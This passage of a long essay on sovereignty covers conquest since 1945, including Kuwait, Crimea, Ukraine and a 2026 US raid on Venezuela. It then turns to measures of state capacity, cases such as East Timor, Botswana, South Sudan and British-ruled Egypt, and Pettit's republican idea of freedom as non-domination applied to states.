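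In Fazal's account, strong states continued to interfere with weak ones after 1945. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 to keep it in the Soviet alliance and installed a friendlier government. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978. Neither annexed any of the country it had invaded, apart from some disputed islands that Vietnam claimed. By Fazal's definition, the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq count as violent state deaths, even though the United States wanted to change those countries' governments, not their borders.

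Iraq nevertheless kept its seat at the UN during the occupation, so its negative sovereignty survived what Fazal counts as a death. That right can be useful even to a state that has lost control of its territory. The United States never recognized the 1940 Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and their diplomats kept working in Washington for the next fifty years. When the Soviet Union broke up, the three countries could present their independence as the end of an illegal occupation rather than as secession.

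About half of the states that have lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, according to Fazal. She finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether they do. Legal status gives resistance movements a claim that other governments already accept, but people still have to press that claim, possibly for decades.

### Taking a small piece

A count of whole states also misses attacks on parts of them. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) uses a new and fuller dataset of conquest attempts and finds that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common after 1945 than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small area first and then tried to avoid a war, a method known as the fait accompli. They have increasingly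 chosen places with few people and no garrison.

In early 1995, for example, the Philippines discovered that China had built structures on Mischief Reef, about 240 kilometres from the Philippine island of Palawan. The Philippine navy was too weak to remove them. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that the reef was part of the Philippines' maritime zone, but China rejected the ruling and still has an airfield there.

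Altman concludes that states have learned to avoid aggression that leads to war, but not to leave borders alone. If a rule against taking territory were the main reason large seizures declined, small ones should have declined too, but they did not. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, add that the land often has too little value to explain the risk. They think the causes often lie in career incentives within armed forces, and that actors frequently seize territory to be seen seizing it. Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College (2026) announced in May, again finds that large conquests have waned while small ones persist.

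A state can also take control of another state's land through an armed group, without moving the border. In January 2025 the rebel movement M23 captured Goma, the largest city in the eastern Congo. UN experts reported that thousands of Rwandan soldiers had fought alongside it, which Rwanda denied. The Security Council unanimously called on Rwanda to withdraw its forces and stop supporting the rebels. M23 still held Goma at the end of the year, though the Congo's legal claim to the city was unchanged.

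### Kuwait and Crimea

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, overran it within two days and soon declared it an Iraqi province. The Security Council demanded a withdrawal on the day of the invasion, imposed sanctions four days later and declared the annexation void. In November it authorized states to use "all necessary means". A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991, and the Kuwaiti government returned.

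Kuwait contributed money and some troops, but it could not have freed itself. Its rescue is the best evidence that negative sovereignty can protect a state that cannot defend itself. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, and few quasi-states could have counted on half a million foreign soldiers. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union, which had shielded many of its friends there, wanted good relations with Washington. Kuwait had close to a tenth of the world's known oil, and Iraqi troops on the Saudi border threatened much more.

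Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 had a very different outcome. Soldiers without insignia surrounded Ukrainian bases in late February, and the Ukrainian forces there gave up almost without fighting. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March after a hurried referendum. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, but the General Assembly then affirmed Ukraine's borders by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Western governments imposed fairly mild sanctions.

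Besides the ordinary right to be left alone, Ukraine had a 1994 promise from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its independence and borders. It gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil after receiving that promise. Still, no other country was willing to fight nuclear-armed Russia when it seized Crimea. Fazal thinks the weak response probably encouraged President Vladimir Putin to go further.

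### Ukraine since 2022

Putin said in 2008 that Ukraine was "not even a state", and in preparation for the full invasion of February 2022 he argued that Soviet Russia had created Ukraine. According to an essay in Aeon, hardly anyone openly defends taking another state's territory by force. Putin did not defend it either, but denied that Ukraine was the kind of entity that could have the right to be left alone.

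In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and only five voted against. Some of the 141 were dissatisfied with their own borders. Fazal quotes Martin Kimani, Kenya's ambassador to the UN, who said that African states had kept the borders they inherited, "not because our borders satisfied us", but because they wanted peace.

Western states sent Ukraine weapons and money and imposed much heavier sanctions, but they did not send troops to fight. Fazal, who wants the rule enforced, agrees that defending Ukraine is probably not worth a third world war. Ukraine survived mainly because its own soldiers stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv. Its status helped it get weapons, but only a government that could mobilize and direct an army could use them. Ukraine is weaker evidence than Kuwait that negative sovereignty protects a state, because Ukraine's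 survival depended so much on its own capacity.

Early in the war in Ukraine, Fazal assessed how much different outcomes would harm the rule against conquest. A puppet government in Kyiv would be terrible for Ukrainians but would not challenge this particular rule. If Russia absorbed Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk and the world accepted it, the rule would be weaker but would survive. Absorbing all of Ukraine would threaten the rule itself. She added that a small violation the world accepted might do more damage in the long run than a large one it rejected.

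Events have since moved towards her middle case. Russia claimed to annex four more regions in September 2022, none of which it wholly controlled, and at the end of 2025 it held about a fifth of the country. On 24 February 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly resolution that supported Ukraine's territorial integrity. The resolution passed with only 93 votes. An American peace plan that leaked in November 2025 would have had the United States recognize Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice. Al Majalla's *Are land grabs becoming the norm in today's world?* warns that Western acceptance of Russia's gains would overturn the rule and make wars of conquest elsewhere more likely.

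Tolerating a conquest is legally different from recognizing it as lawful. The case of the Baltic states suggests that this difference can matter fifty years later, though it would probably be little comfort to someone in Donetsk.

### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York, where he faced charges of drug trafficking. President Donald Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela until it could arrange a transition, and talked openly about the country's oil. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president two days later.

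American officials described the raid as a law-enforcement operation. The raid is hard to fit into any exception to the ban on force, since Venezuela had not carried out an armed attack on the United States, the Security Council had not authorized the use of force, and the government in Caracas had not consented. Many states had refused to accept Maduro's claim to have won the 2024 election, with good reason. But the right to be free from attack belongs to Venezuela, which does not lose it when its president steals an election. The Security Council met on 5 January, but the American veto ruled out any action against the United States.

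In a close precedent, the United States invaded Panama in December 1989, captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega, and put him on trial in Florida. The General Assembly deplored the invasion by 75 votes to 20, and Panama remained independent. Less than a year later, the same American government led the campaign to free Kuwait in the name of the UN Charter.

Venezuela kept its borders and its UN seat in January 2026, so it would not appear on a list of conquered states. This fits the record since 1945, in which a weak state's territory has been much safer than its government. Negative sovereignty also covers interference with who governs, but its protection against conquest has worked best.

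### Why have so many survived?

Any of several causes could explain the sudden drop in conquest, and they are hard to separate because most of them appeared at about the same time. The UN Charter, nuclear weapons and American dominance all date from 1945, and world trade grew rapidly in the following decades.

Fazal gives most of the credit to a norm, meaning a shared standard of appropriate behaviour. In her account, governments do not have to be good to follow it. Some do not want more land, some fear punishment, and some think territorial disputes are a main cause of war and want fewer of them. A few may have absorbed the norm so deeply that conquest no longer occurs to them.

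The best evidence for her view comes from cases in which a victor could have kept territory but did not. In 1979 Tanzania invaded Uganda after a Ugandan attack, overthrew Idi Amin and occupied the capital, but later withdrew without annexing any territory. Fear of starting a war cannot explain this, because Tanzania had already fought and won the war. American power does not explain it well either, since the United States had done little to protect Amin's Uganda. Tanzania may not have wanted the expense of ruling its neighbour, but nineteenth-century conquerors often took poor and expensive places.

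American power does explain a good deal about rescues. No other country could have led the operation in Kuwait. In *State Death* (2007), Fazal argued that the United States had largely imposed the norm on others, and warned that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. Her warning looks more plausible now than it did for most of the years since. In January 2026, within weeks of the raid on Caracas, Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs to obtain Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. He withdrew the threat within days and said he would not use force. The 1970 declaration covers this kind of economic pressure, but opposition from European governments and financial markets probably influenced him more.

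Nuclear weapons gave the great powers a strong reason to avoid fighting one another, which may have discouraged them from conquering one another's clients. But they cannot explain why African states with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies so rarely annexed their neighbours. Nuclear weapons can also help an attacker by deterring other states from defending its victim. In 1991 the coalition could fight Iraq over Kuwait without risking a nuclear war, but the risk of one with Russia is the main reason no other state went to war for Ukraine.

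Rwandan and Ugandan troops took minerals from the eastern Congo during the war that began in 1998, but neither government annexed the land. A norm against changing borders can explain this, whereas falling gains from conquest cannot. Conquest may have become less profitable because trade, as Fazal accepts, lets countries obtain resources without seizing the land they come from, and because a conqueror gains little from an economy that depends on skilled people who can leave. But this fits Denmark better than the Congo, whose gold and coltan, an ore used in electronics, remain well worth stealing.

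Altman, the most serious critic of the norm, thinks that the change in conquest is a symptom of war's decline rather than its cause, and that most evidence for the norm's influence fails when tested against his data. The small territorial seizures in his data show that governments will break the rule when they expect to get away with it. They are weaker evidence about what protects whole states, since a government that takes an empty reef might still rule out absorbing a neighbour. Most plausibly, the norm has discouraged annexation, especially of entire states, while power and interest have determined whether anyone helps when the norm fails. Neither the norm nor the power and interests of other states have done much to stop strong states from choosing who governs weak ones.

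### When restraint has held

The record since 1816 suggests that a state which cannot defend itself has been safest under the following conditions:

- Stronger states have little to gain by taking it over, or can get what they want from it through trade, aid or payment.
- Conquest would cost more than it is worth, because the population would resist for a long time or other states would impose heavy penalties.
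- Some power able to defeat an attacker is willing to do so, and the attacker has neither a veto nor nuclear weapons to prevent it.
- An attack would be too large and obvious for others to ignore, unlike the occupation of an empty reef or the secret arming of rebels.
- The strong states find the rule useful to themselves, for example because it keeps their own borders stable and reduces the number of wars they have to worry about.
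- They accept the weak state as a member of the group that the rule protects.

Fazal finds evidence from the colonial period that membership matters. African and Asian states that had only trade agreements with Britain or France were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that also had British or French embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab, whose rulers often took them as recognition. But Britain had not really recognized these states. It never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later conquered them. It may have withheld the missions because it already saw these states as places it could take.

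A state can survive without meeting every condition. Kuwait's oil made it worth conquering, but also gave the United States a strong reason to free it. Tuvalu is safer, since nobody would gain much by conquering it and Australia has promised to help, but it controls very little of what protects it. It can choose its friends and protest at the UN, but it cannot make conquest unprofitable, compel Australia to keep its promise, or stop a great power from deciding that the rule against conquest is no longer useful.

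## What does positive sovereignty consist of, and can it be given?

Tuvalu is weak mainly because it is tiny. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than 100 million people, about as much land as Western Europe and more cobalt than any other country, and its governments have still struggled to run primary schools. The constitution of 2006 promised free primary education, but most parents kept paying the fees that teachers lived on. When President Félix Tshisekedi abolished the fees in 2019, about four million more children enrolled. Many teachers went unpaid because the government could not find enough money, while the payroll included others who did not exist.

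### What it takes to govern

Jackson used the term "positive sovereignty" for a government's ability to be its own master and provide for its people. Schooling is one of the public services this involves, and running a school in a remote district takes most of that ability. The government has to control armed force in the district, or teachers will not dare to go there, and it has to raise revenue to pay them. It needs an administration that knows roughly how many children live there, which is hard in the Congo because the country has not completed a census since 1984. It also needs courts and auditors, so that an official who steals the teachers' wages will probably lose his job.

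Somebody also has to decide that schooling will be free. Choosing a policy and carrying it out are different abilities, and a government can have one without much of the other. Tshisekedi chose free schooling but could only partly provide it. Conversely, a ministry can run excellent schools on a budget and curriculum that a foreign power wrote.

Most of these abilities depend on one another. In some places tax collectors need police protection, and unpaid police officers tend to collect money at roadblocks. This makes capacity hard to hand over in pieces. A donor can deliver two hundred police cars in a month, but unless the police force has mechanics, a fuel budget and commanders who do not sell off the parts, the cars will soon stand idle.

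### The sovereignty gap

In *Closing the Sovereignty Gap*, Ghani, Lockhart and Carnahan (2005) define the sovereignty gap as the difference between what other states presume a state can do when they treat it as sovereign and what it can do. All three had worked on rebuilding Afghanistan, where Ashraf Ghani was finance minister from 2002 to 2004, and Michael Carnahan had also advised on East Timor's budget. They list ten functions that a modern state has to perform.

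| Function | What they would look for |
|---|---|
| Legitimate monopoly on violence | The state protects people and property, and citizens accept its use of force |
| Administrative control | Its authority reaches across the whole territory |
| Public finances | Its own revenue is large compared with foreign aid |
| Human capital | It invests in schools, universities and preventive health care |
| Citizenship | Rights and duties are the same across regions, religions and ethnic groups |
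| Infrastructure | Transport, water and power reach the countryside as well as the cities |
| The market | Law protects property and enforces contracts |
| State assets | It manages natural resources and licenses industries in ways that create wealth |
| International relations | It can make treaties, and lenders trust it |
| Rule of law | Rulers obey rules and succeed one another by them |

Ghani and Lockhart, who later developed the list in their book *Fixing Failed States* (2008), themselves asked why there should be ten functions instead of nine or eleven. The standard is also recent. According to the 2005 paper, nineteenth-century states mainly provided security, so few of the governments that colonized Africa would have met the standard.

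Ghani and colleagues propose giving each state function three or four measurable indicators and combining them into a sovereignty index. An independent body would publish each country's results every year, and donors would use them to plan about a decade of help. The Institute for State Effectiveness's *Making States* (2019) suggests that such an index might also help to decide when intervention in one or all of a state's functions is desirable or legal. This use is uncomfortably close to the capacity test that the UN General Assembly rejected in 1960. A low score would put a government's right to be left alone in doubt, and whoever compiled the index would have considerable power over weak states.

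The paper is more persuasive about how aid can widen the gap. In Afghanistan about 280,000 civil servants earned an average of $50 a month. Another 50,000 or so Afghans worked for the UN, charities and foreign aid agencies, where support staff could earn up to $1,000. Managers left the ministries for menial jobs in aid offices. Donors typically required Tanzania to write 1,200 reports a year. Ghani and colleagues wanted donors to put their money through the national budget instead, commit it for more than a year at a time, and agree in advance when the state would take over each function.

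Ghani became president of Afghanistan in 2014 and had almost seven years to close the gap. Near the end of his presidency, foreign grants still funded about three-quarters of public spending. When American forces withdrew in 2021, the Afghan army collapsed within weeks, and Ghani fled on 15 August as the Taliban reached Kabul. He and his colleagues had written that no state can be sovereign while it relies on outsiders to fund its ongoing operations. The collapse supports that claim, but it is a poor test of their remedy because much of the aid had continued to bypass the Afghan budget.

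### How to measure capacity

To measure a government's capacity to govern, economists often start with tax revenue as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. To tax people, a government must find them, record what they earn or buy, and make them pay, so one that taxes well can probably do other things well. Denmark collects about 45 per cent of GDP. Somalia collected 2.9 per cent in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends in Africa, 2013-2023* (2025).

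The measure fails badly for Singapore. According to the OECD, Singapore's government collected 12.1 per cent of GDP in tax in 2022, while the Congo's collected 12.5 per cent. Singapore could collect far more but chooses not to. It also earns a large income from invested reserves, and the compulsory savings that pay for most of its people's pensions do not count as tax. Its taxes came to roughly $11,000 per resident, against roughly $80 in the Congo.

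Changes in the ratio of tax to GDP can also mislead. Timor-Leste (formerly East Timor) collected 6.4 per cent less tax in 2024 than in 2023. Its ratio still rose because GDP fell even further, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends in Asia and the Pacific* (2026). The Congo's ratio fell by 2.1 percentage points in 2023, the largest drop among 38 African countries. Its tax officials had surely not become that much less capable in a year, but mineral prices had fallen, which probably reduced what mining companies owed.

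The Fragile States Index is broader. It adds up twelve scores of up to 10 points each, so the worst possible total is 120. The table combines its latest totals, from The Fund for Peace's *Fragile States Index Annual Report 2024* (2024), with recent tax figures. Ratri (2026) reports the Singapore tax figure from the OECD's latest edition.

| | Population | Tax as a share of GDP | Fragile States Index, 2024 |
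|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 6 million | about 45% (2024) | 15.9 |
| Singapore | 6 million | 13.4% (2024) | 25.4 |
| DR Congo | over 100 million | about 10% (2023) | 106.7 |

These totals are more plausible than the tax ratios, but they combine a government's abilities with its misfortunes. Ukraine scored as more fragile (93.1) than Uganda (91.1), although the Ukrainian government was paying pensions, running trains and directing a large army against Russia. The index counts refugees, economic decline and foreign intervention, all of which an invasion can cause in a capable state. A ranking by violence alone would be worse. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) ranks Russia last and the Congo third from last.

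A single total score also does not show what kind of weakness a state has. IDOS (2025), a German development institute, therefore rates authority, capacity and legitimacy separately. Russia and Venezuela score low on capacity and legitimacy but higher on authority, while Somalia and Yemen score low on all three.

Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, treat capacity as something that nobody can observe directly but that leaves traces in many statistics. They define it as the ability to perform a state's core functions, such as defence, internal order, basic infrastructure and raising revenue. They then collect 21 indicators of a state's power to tax, to coerce and to administer, ranging from the mix of taxes to the frequency of censuses. Their model describes each indicator like this:

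*indicator = constant + weight × capacity + error*

Each indicator has its own constant and weight, which are the same for every country. Capacity varies by country and year. A computer estimates the most plausible weights and capacity scores from all the data, and how uncertain each score is. This is like judging a pupil's general ability from marks in many exams, some of which the pupil missed.

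The resulting scores run from −2.31 to 2.96. They correlate strongly, at 0.83, with the World Bank's rating of a country's statistical services, but hardly at all, at 0.03, with the number of police officers per person, perhaps because weakness itself leads some rulers to hire many police. The scores also predict outcomes that the model did not use. Economists had earlier posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see whether the post office would send them back. Among countries of similar income, a capacity score one point higher was associated with about 21 percentage points more letters returned and an average return about 69 days faster.

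Hanson and Sigman tried to estimate the three kinds of capacity separately, but only the model with a single score gave stable results. They infer that the three develop together, which is believable for whole countries over decades but less so for a particular ministry or province. QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, downloaded in November 2025, also ends in 2015, so it doesn't cover the fall of Kabul in 2021.

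A state can have high capacity without being large. Hanson and Sigman place Singapore among the 25 highest-scoring countries for 2015, and they find a very low correlation between capacity and population. A large territory can even make a country harder to govern. Goma is about 1,500 kilometres from the Congolese capital, and no road between them is usable all the way, while a Singaporean official can reach any school in the country within about an hour.

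None of these measures records very well who makes the decisions. Hanson and Sigman deliberately leave a state's autonomy out of their definition. Foreign rule lowers the score on one of their 21 indicators, but an efficient foreign administration could score as well as an independent government on the other 20.

### Provision and direction in East Timor

East Timor had a foreign administration of this kind from 1999 to 2002. Indonesia had invaded the former Portuguese colony in 1975. In August 1999, nearly four-fifths of Timorese voters chose independence in a UN-organized referendum. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and burned most of the public buildings. Indonesians had held most of the senior government posts, and they left.

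In October 1999 the UN Security Council gave a new mission all legislative and executive power in East Timor, including control of the courts. Sérgio Vieira de Mello, the Brazilian diplomat in charge, could make laws, appoint judges and set taxes. His administration made the US dollar the official currency. Peacekeepers restored order, foreign police patrolled the streets, and aid agencies distributed food and helped to reopen schools. By 2001 the Timorese were much safer and better supplied than in late 1999.

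The Timorese were receiving political goods, which is provision. Vieira de Mello and the Security Council had direction, meaning the power to decide which goods to supply and to control how they were supplied. A Timorese farmer who wanted the mission to spend less on its own staff and more on roads could complain but could not vote anyone out. Jarat Chopra, who resigned from the mission in 2000 after running its office for district administration, compared the UN's legal position to that of a pre-constitutional king.

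The mission did share some of its power. From July 2000 Timorese held half the seats in an eight-member cabinet, and an assembly elected in 2001 wrote the constitution. Vieira de Mello kept the final say until independence on 20 May 2002. This was still government by outsiders, but it was far from a colonial conquest, because most Timorese had wanted the UN to come and the arrangement was meant to be temporary.

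Being one's own master is half of Jackson's definition of positive sovereignty, and providing a population with services cannot give it that. A well-served population is in much the same position as patients in a good hospital, who have no say in how it is run and may be content with that because they came for treatment. But the patients cannot keep a ward open if the owners close it, and being treated does not teach them to run a hospital. Similarly, services may meet a population's urgent needs, but the people neither control those services nor have the means to replace them.

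Outsiders can provide services under the government's direction. Ghani and colleagues accept that foreign agencies may run clinics or manage a treasury for a time, if they work within national policy and have a date for handing over. A useful test is whether the government can change the provider's instructions, dismiss the provider and find a replacement. If only one organization knows how to run the payroll, the legal right to dismiss it is of little use.

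The UN left East Timor with a constitution and an elected government, but weak security forces. In 2006 the government dismissed nearly 600 striking soldiers, around 40 per cent of the army. Soldiers and police fought each other in the capital, and about 150,000 people fled their homes. Australian troops returned at the government's request, and UN police stayed until 2012.

Timor-Leste has done better since. Governments have changed peacefully after elections, and its fragility score of 74.8 is slightly better than that of the Philippines. The government pays for most of its budget from a fund of past oil and gas income. Taxes brought in only 10.0 per cent of GDP in 2024, as Ratri reports, but the oil money is Timor-Leste's own, so the government decides how to spend it.

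### Three new states

Opponents of colonial rule often argued that people learn to govern only by governing. If so, independence should lead to the capacity to govern, and the General Assembly was right not to require that capacity first.

Botswana's history supports this hope. When it became independent from Britain in 1966, it had 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 citizens with university degrees, according to *An African Success Story* (2003) by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. British grants paid much of the government's running costs. Over the next three decades Botswana's economy grew faster than almost any other, mainly because of diamonds, and the government spent much of the income on schools, clinics and roads. Its fragility score of 53.6 is now slightly better than Greece's. In 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost an election and gave up power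 within days.

Sovereign status contributed to this. Britain had long considered handing the territory to South Africa, which would have put its people under apartheid. Independence ended that possibility and let the government negotiate for itself, both with the mining company De Beers and for a larger share of the region's customs revenue. The first president, Seretse Khama, also transferred mineral rights from the chiefdoms, including his own, to the state. For years he kept foreign civil servants in many senior posts instead of replacing them with untrained citizens. These officials did much of the work of government but answered to Botswana's ministers.

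Singapore is weaker evidence, because it had much of its capacity before independence. It had governed its internal affairs since 1959, and when it separated from Malaysia in August 1965 it had a working port, a competent civil service and a public housing programme that had built tens of thousands of flats. Sovereignty added control over defence, trade and foreign policy.

But Singapore's history supports the General Assembly's distrust of judgements about readiness. Ghani and colleagues recall that the consensus in the early 1950s was that Burma and the Philippines would be East Asia's economic stars and that Singapore had very little prospect of growth or stability. The latest fragility scores are 25.4 for Singapore, 75.1 for the Philippines and 100.0 for Myanmar (formerly Burma).

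South Sudan became independent from Sudan on 9 July 2011, after nearly 99 per cent of voters had chosen secession, and joined the UN five days later. It had oil, much foreign goodwill and six years' practice in self-government, but its army was made up largely of former rival militias, whose commanders expected payment. In January 2012, during a dispute with Sudan over pipeline fees, the government shut down the oil wells that supplied about 98 per cent of its revenue. Civil war broke out in December 2013 between supporters of President Salva Kiir and those of Riek Machar, his former deputy. By one estimate, the war had caused nearly 400,000 deaths by 2018, including those from hunger and disease. South Sudan's fragility score is 109.0, the third worst in the world.

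Alex de Waal argues in *When Kleptocracy Becomes Insolvent* (2014) that South Sudan's government had been buying its commanders' loyalty with oil money and could no longer afford to after the oil shutdown. Botswana's leaders had diamonds, but they did not have to buy off armed rivals, and their people already shared fairly strong traditions of public assembly and chiefly accountability. In both countries sovereignty gave politicians control of mineral wealth, and the results depended mostly on whom they had to satisfy with it. South Sudan is enough to show that sovereign status does not reliably produce the capacity to govern, though three countries cannot prove a general rule.

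### Do secure borders keep weak states weak?

The political scientist Boaz Atzili argues in *When Good Fences Make Bad Neighbors* (2006) and a later book that a rule against changing borders by force helps keep weak states weak. In the past, rulers who feared conquest had to tax their subjects, build an army and win some loyalty. States that failed tended to disappear. If other states guarantee the borders, a ruler can neglect distant provinces and still keep the whole country.

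In Prussia, fear of invasion led to a stronger state. Foreign armies marched through its scattered lands almost at will during the Thirty Years' War, which ended in 1648. Its ruler, Frederick William, then built an army that reached about 30,000 men by his death in 1688, and the officials who collected money for it became a central administration. Poland's nobles refused to pay for a comparable army, and Prussia later helped divide up their country.

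Atzili adds that wars in weak states spread to their neighbors. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the killers fled into the eastern Congo, then called Zaire, and raided Rwanda from the refugee camps. President Mobutu Sese Seko's government was too weak to stop them. Rwanda invaded in 1996 and helped to overthrow him, and a larger war began in 1998. Enormous numbers of people died, even though the rule against conquest held throughout.

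The obvious reply is that Botswana had the same protection as the Congo and still built a capable state, so secure borders alone cannot keep a country weak. Atzili can answer that his argument concerns states that already lack both effective institutions and a shared identity. He can also point out that some of the best state-builders felt unsafe. Singapore introduced conscription in 1967, soon after an undeclared war with Indonesia in which saboteurs bombed the city, and South African commandos raided Botswana's capital in 1985.

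Hanson and Sigman's estimates are harder for him to explain. Capacity rose in most countries between 1975 and 2015, when conquest was very rare, and some of the largest gains were in Uganda, Rwanda and Lesotho. The threat of war has also often failed to build states. Miguel Centeno found in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that Latin American governments paid for their nineteenth-century wars mostly with loans and customs duties, and ended up with debts instead of strong tax offices. Accounts of European state-building can make war look more productive than it was, because they tend to focus on the winners. Many of the losing states were eliminated by force, as Fazal's count shows, and the competition did not give their people better governments of their own.

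Rivalry is only one possible cause. Hanson (2019) also considers terrain, social diversity, colonial history, regime type and international assistance. Atzili is probably right that the rule against conquest removed a real incentive to build state capacity, and nothing as strong has replaced it in places like the Congo. But the fear of conquest helps only a government that can respond by raising taxes and organizing itself, and without the rule many weak states would have been conquered.

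### Egypt after 1882

A government can also lose its capacity while its rulers keep their titles. Egypt in the 1870s was a province of the Ottoman Empire, so it lacked full negative sovereignty, but its ruler, the khedive, had his own ministers, army and tax system, and could borrow abroad. Khedive Ismail borrowed heavily, partly to build railways, canals and palaces. When he could not repay his European creditors in 1876, British and French officials began to supervise Egypt's revenue and spending, and two years later a Briton and a Frenchman joined the cabinet. After Ismail dismissed them in 1879, their governments pressed the Ottoman sultan to remove him, and his son Tewfik took his place.

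Egyptian army officers led by Ahmed Urabi then challenged both Tewfik and the foreigners. Britain invaded in 1882, defeated Urabi and kept Tewfik on the throne. It promised to leave soon, but its troops stayed until 1956, first under the occupation and later under treaties.

Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, was the most powerful man in Egypt from 1883 to 1907, though officially he was only Britain's consul-general. In January 1884 the British foreign secretary instructed him that Egyptian ministers must follow British advice on important questions or give up their posts. The prime minister, Sharif Pasha, resigned at once rather than follow British advice to abandon Sudan. British advisers worked inside the ministries, and the one at the finance ministry could veto major financial decisions. Alfred Milner, who had worked in that ministry, called the arrangement a "veiled protectorate".

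British control brought some benefits. Officials balanced the budget, repaired the irrigation system, largely ended forced labour on the canals and completed a dam at Aswan in 1902. But they spent very little on education, and Egyptians had to found their first modern university with private money in 1908. The water supply was better than under Ismail, but not many more Egyptians could run a ministry. As in East Timor, public services improved under foreign control, but in Egypt nobody had set a date for handing control back.

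In January 1893 Tewfik's young successor, Abbas II, appointed a new prime minister without asking Baring, now Lord Cromer. Cromer objected, and the appointee lost the post within three days. The British let Abbas choose a replacement acceptable to Cromer, and Abbas promised to take British advice in future. After that, British officials seldom had to overrule him so openly.

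## Is freedom from interference enough if others could interfere at will?

Cromer overruled Abbas II of Egypt less often after 1893, but he had as much power over him as before. Abbas had learned what would happen if he appointed the wrong prime minister, so a count of British interventions would wrongly suggest that he had become freer. Most theories of liberty can explain why he was no freer, since they treat a threat as interference and Cromer had in effect made one. A harder case for these theories is a ruler who could do the same but has never threatened anybody.

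### The kindly master

A slave with a kind and rather lazy master may go where she likes, marry whom she likes and never hear a threat. If freedom is only the absence of interference, she is about as free as her neighbours. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who discusses such cases in *Republicanism* (1997), thinks she is not free, because her master can end the arrangement whenever he wants and she cannot stop him. He may also die and leave her to a crueller son. According to Social Europe's *The Liberal Conception Of ‘Freedom’ Is Incapable Of Addressing The Problems*, she may have to cultivate her master's kindness, which typically leads to self-censorship.

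In Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it with impunity and need not consider the interests of the people it affects. Pettit and others call freedom from such power republican freedom, after the Roman republic and its later admirers.

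By this definition, interference can also occur without domination. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only with a day's notice. He begs for it at midnight and she refuses. She is interfering with him, but on his own instructions, which he can cancel tomorrow.

In a lecture printed in shortened form by the London Review of Books, Quentin Skinner traced the republican idea through the English Parliament's quarrels with Charles I. In 1628 members complained that the king had forced people to lend him money and had jailed some without showing cause. They objected even more to his claim that he could do so whenever he thought it necessary, because everyone else would then hold their property and liberty only by his favour. The pamphleteer Henry Parker later attacked Ship Money, a tax Charles levied without Parliament's consent,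 objecting that "we all, and all that we have, are at his discretion".

These men had read about the effects of such power in the work of the Roman historian Tacitus. He describes senators competing to propose whatever they thought the emperor Tiberius wanted, though nobody had threatened them. Tiberius despised them for it, and as he left the Senate he used to remark in Greek on how ready they were to be slaves.

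### States that others choose to leave alone

The Romans applied the same idea to peoples. In Livy's history, a spokesman for the Greek cities trying to repair relations with Rome describes a free people as one that can stand by itself and does not depend on the will of others.

Finland after 1944 did not quite meet that standard. It had lost two wars against the Soviet Union and about a tenth of its territory, but it kept its elections, its courts and a market economy. In most years Moscow interfered little, and Finns took care to keep it that way. In 1961 the Soviet Union proposed military consultations, and Olavi Honka soon withdrew as a candidate against President Urho Kekkonen, whom Moscow trusted. In 1974 a leading Finnish publisher declined to print Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* without any Soviet censor having to ban it, and the first volume in Finnish came out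 in Sweden. Finland had negative sovereignty and provided for its people about as well as most of Western Europe did, but its leaders and publishers still had to consider how the Soviet Union might react.

Pettit extended his theory to states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). He wants every people to have an effective state that represents it and is not dominated by outside bodies, such as stronger states, multinational companies and international agencies. These bodies can get their way without acting if the weaker state knows they are watching and would step in against a choice they disliked. Pettit calls this invigilation, as in an exam hall, where a supervisor can keep order without speaking to anyone.

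This theory does not have to treat a state as a kind of person. As Varda and Anđelković (2024) explain in *The Great Invigilator*, Pettit sees a republican state as a joint project that its citizens have built in order to act together, so anyone who dominates the state also dominates them.

In *What is a Free State?* (2016), Miriam Ronzoni, the defender of positive sovereignty, and the political theorist Cécile Laborde argue that globalization has created forms of unchecked power that let other states and private bodies dominate a state, and that this exposes its citizens to domination too. A tobacco company can have such power. In 2010 Philip Morris brought a claim under an investment treaty over Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets. Uruguay won in 2016, with an American charity helping to pay for its defence. New Zealand delayed its own law on plain packets while it waited for legal cases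 against Australia to end, although nobody had brought a case against New Zealand.

It is less clear that a whole market can dominate a state. Varda and Anđelković, following Laborde and Ronzoni, point to governments that loosen labour laws to compete for investment, and conclude that a structure can dominate even if nobody in it intends to. In their view a government's consent does not make this just, since many governments opened their economies because they feared the consequences of refusing. But if domination is a power to interfere at will, a market does not seem to have it, because a market has no will. No single tax haven could end tax competition by changing its own policy, whereas Philip Morris could have dropped its claim. It seems clearer to say that competition reduces a government's capacity, and to keep "domination" for companies and states that can choose whether to use their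 power.

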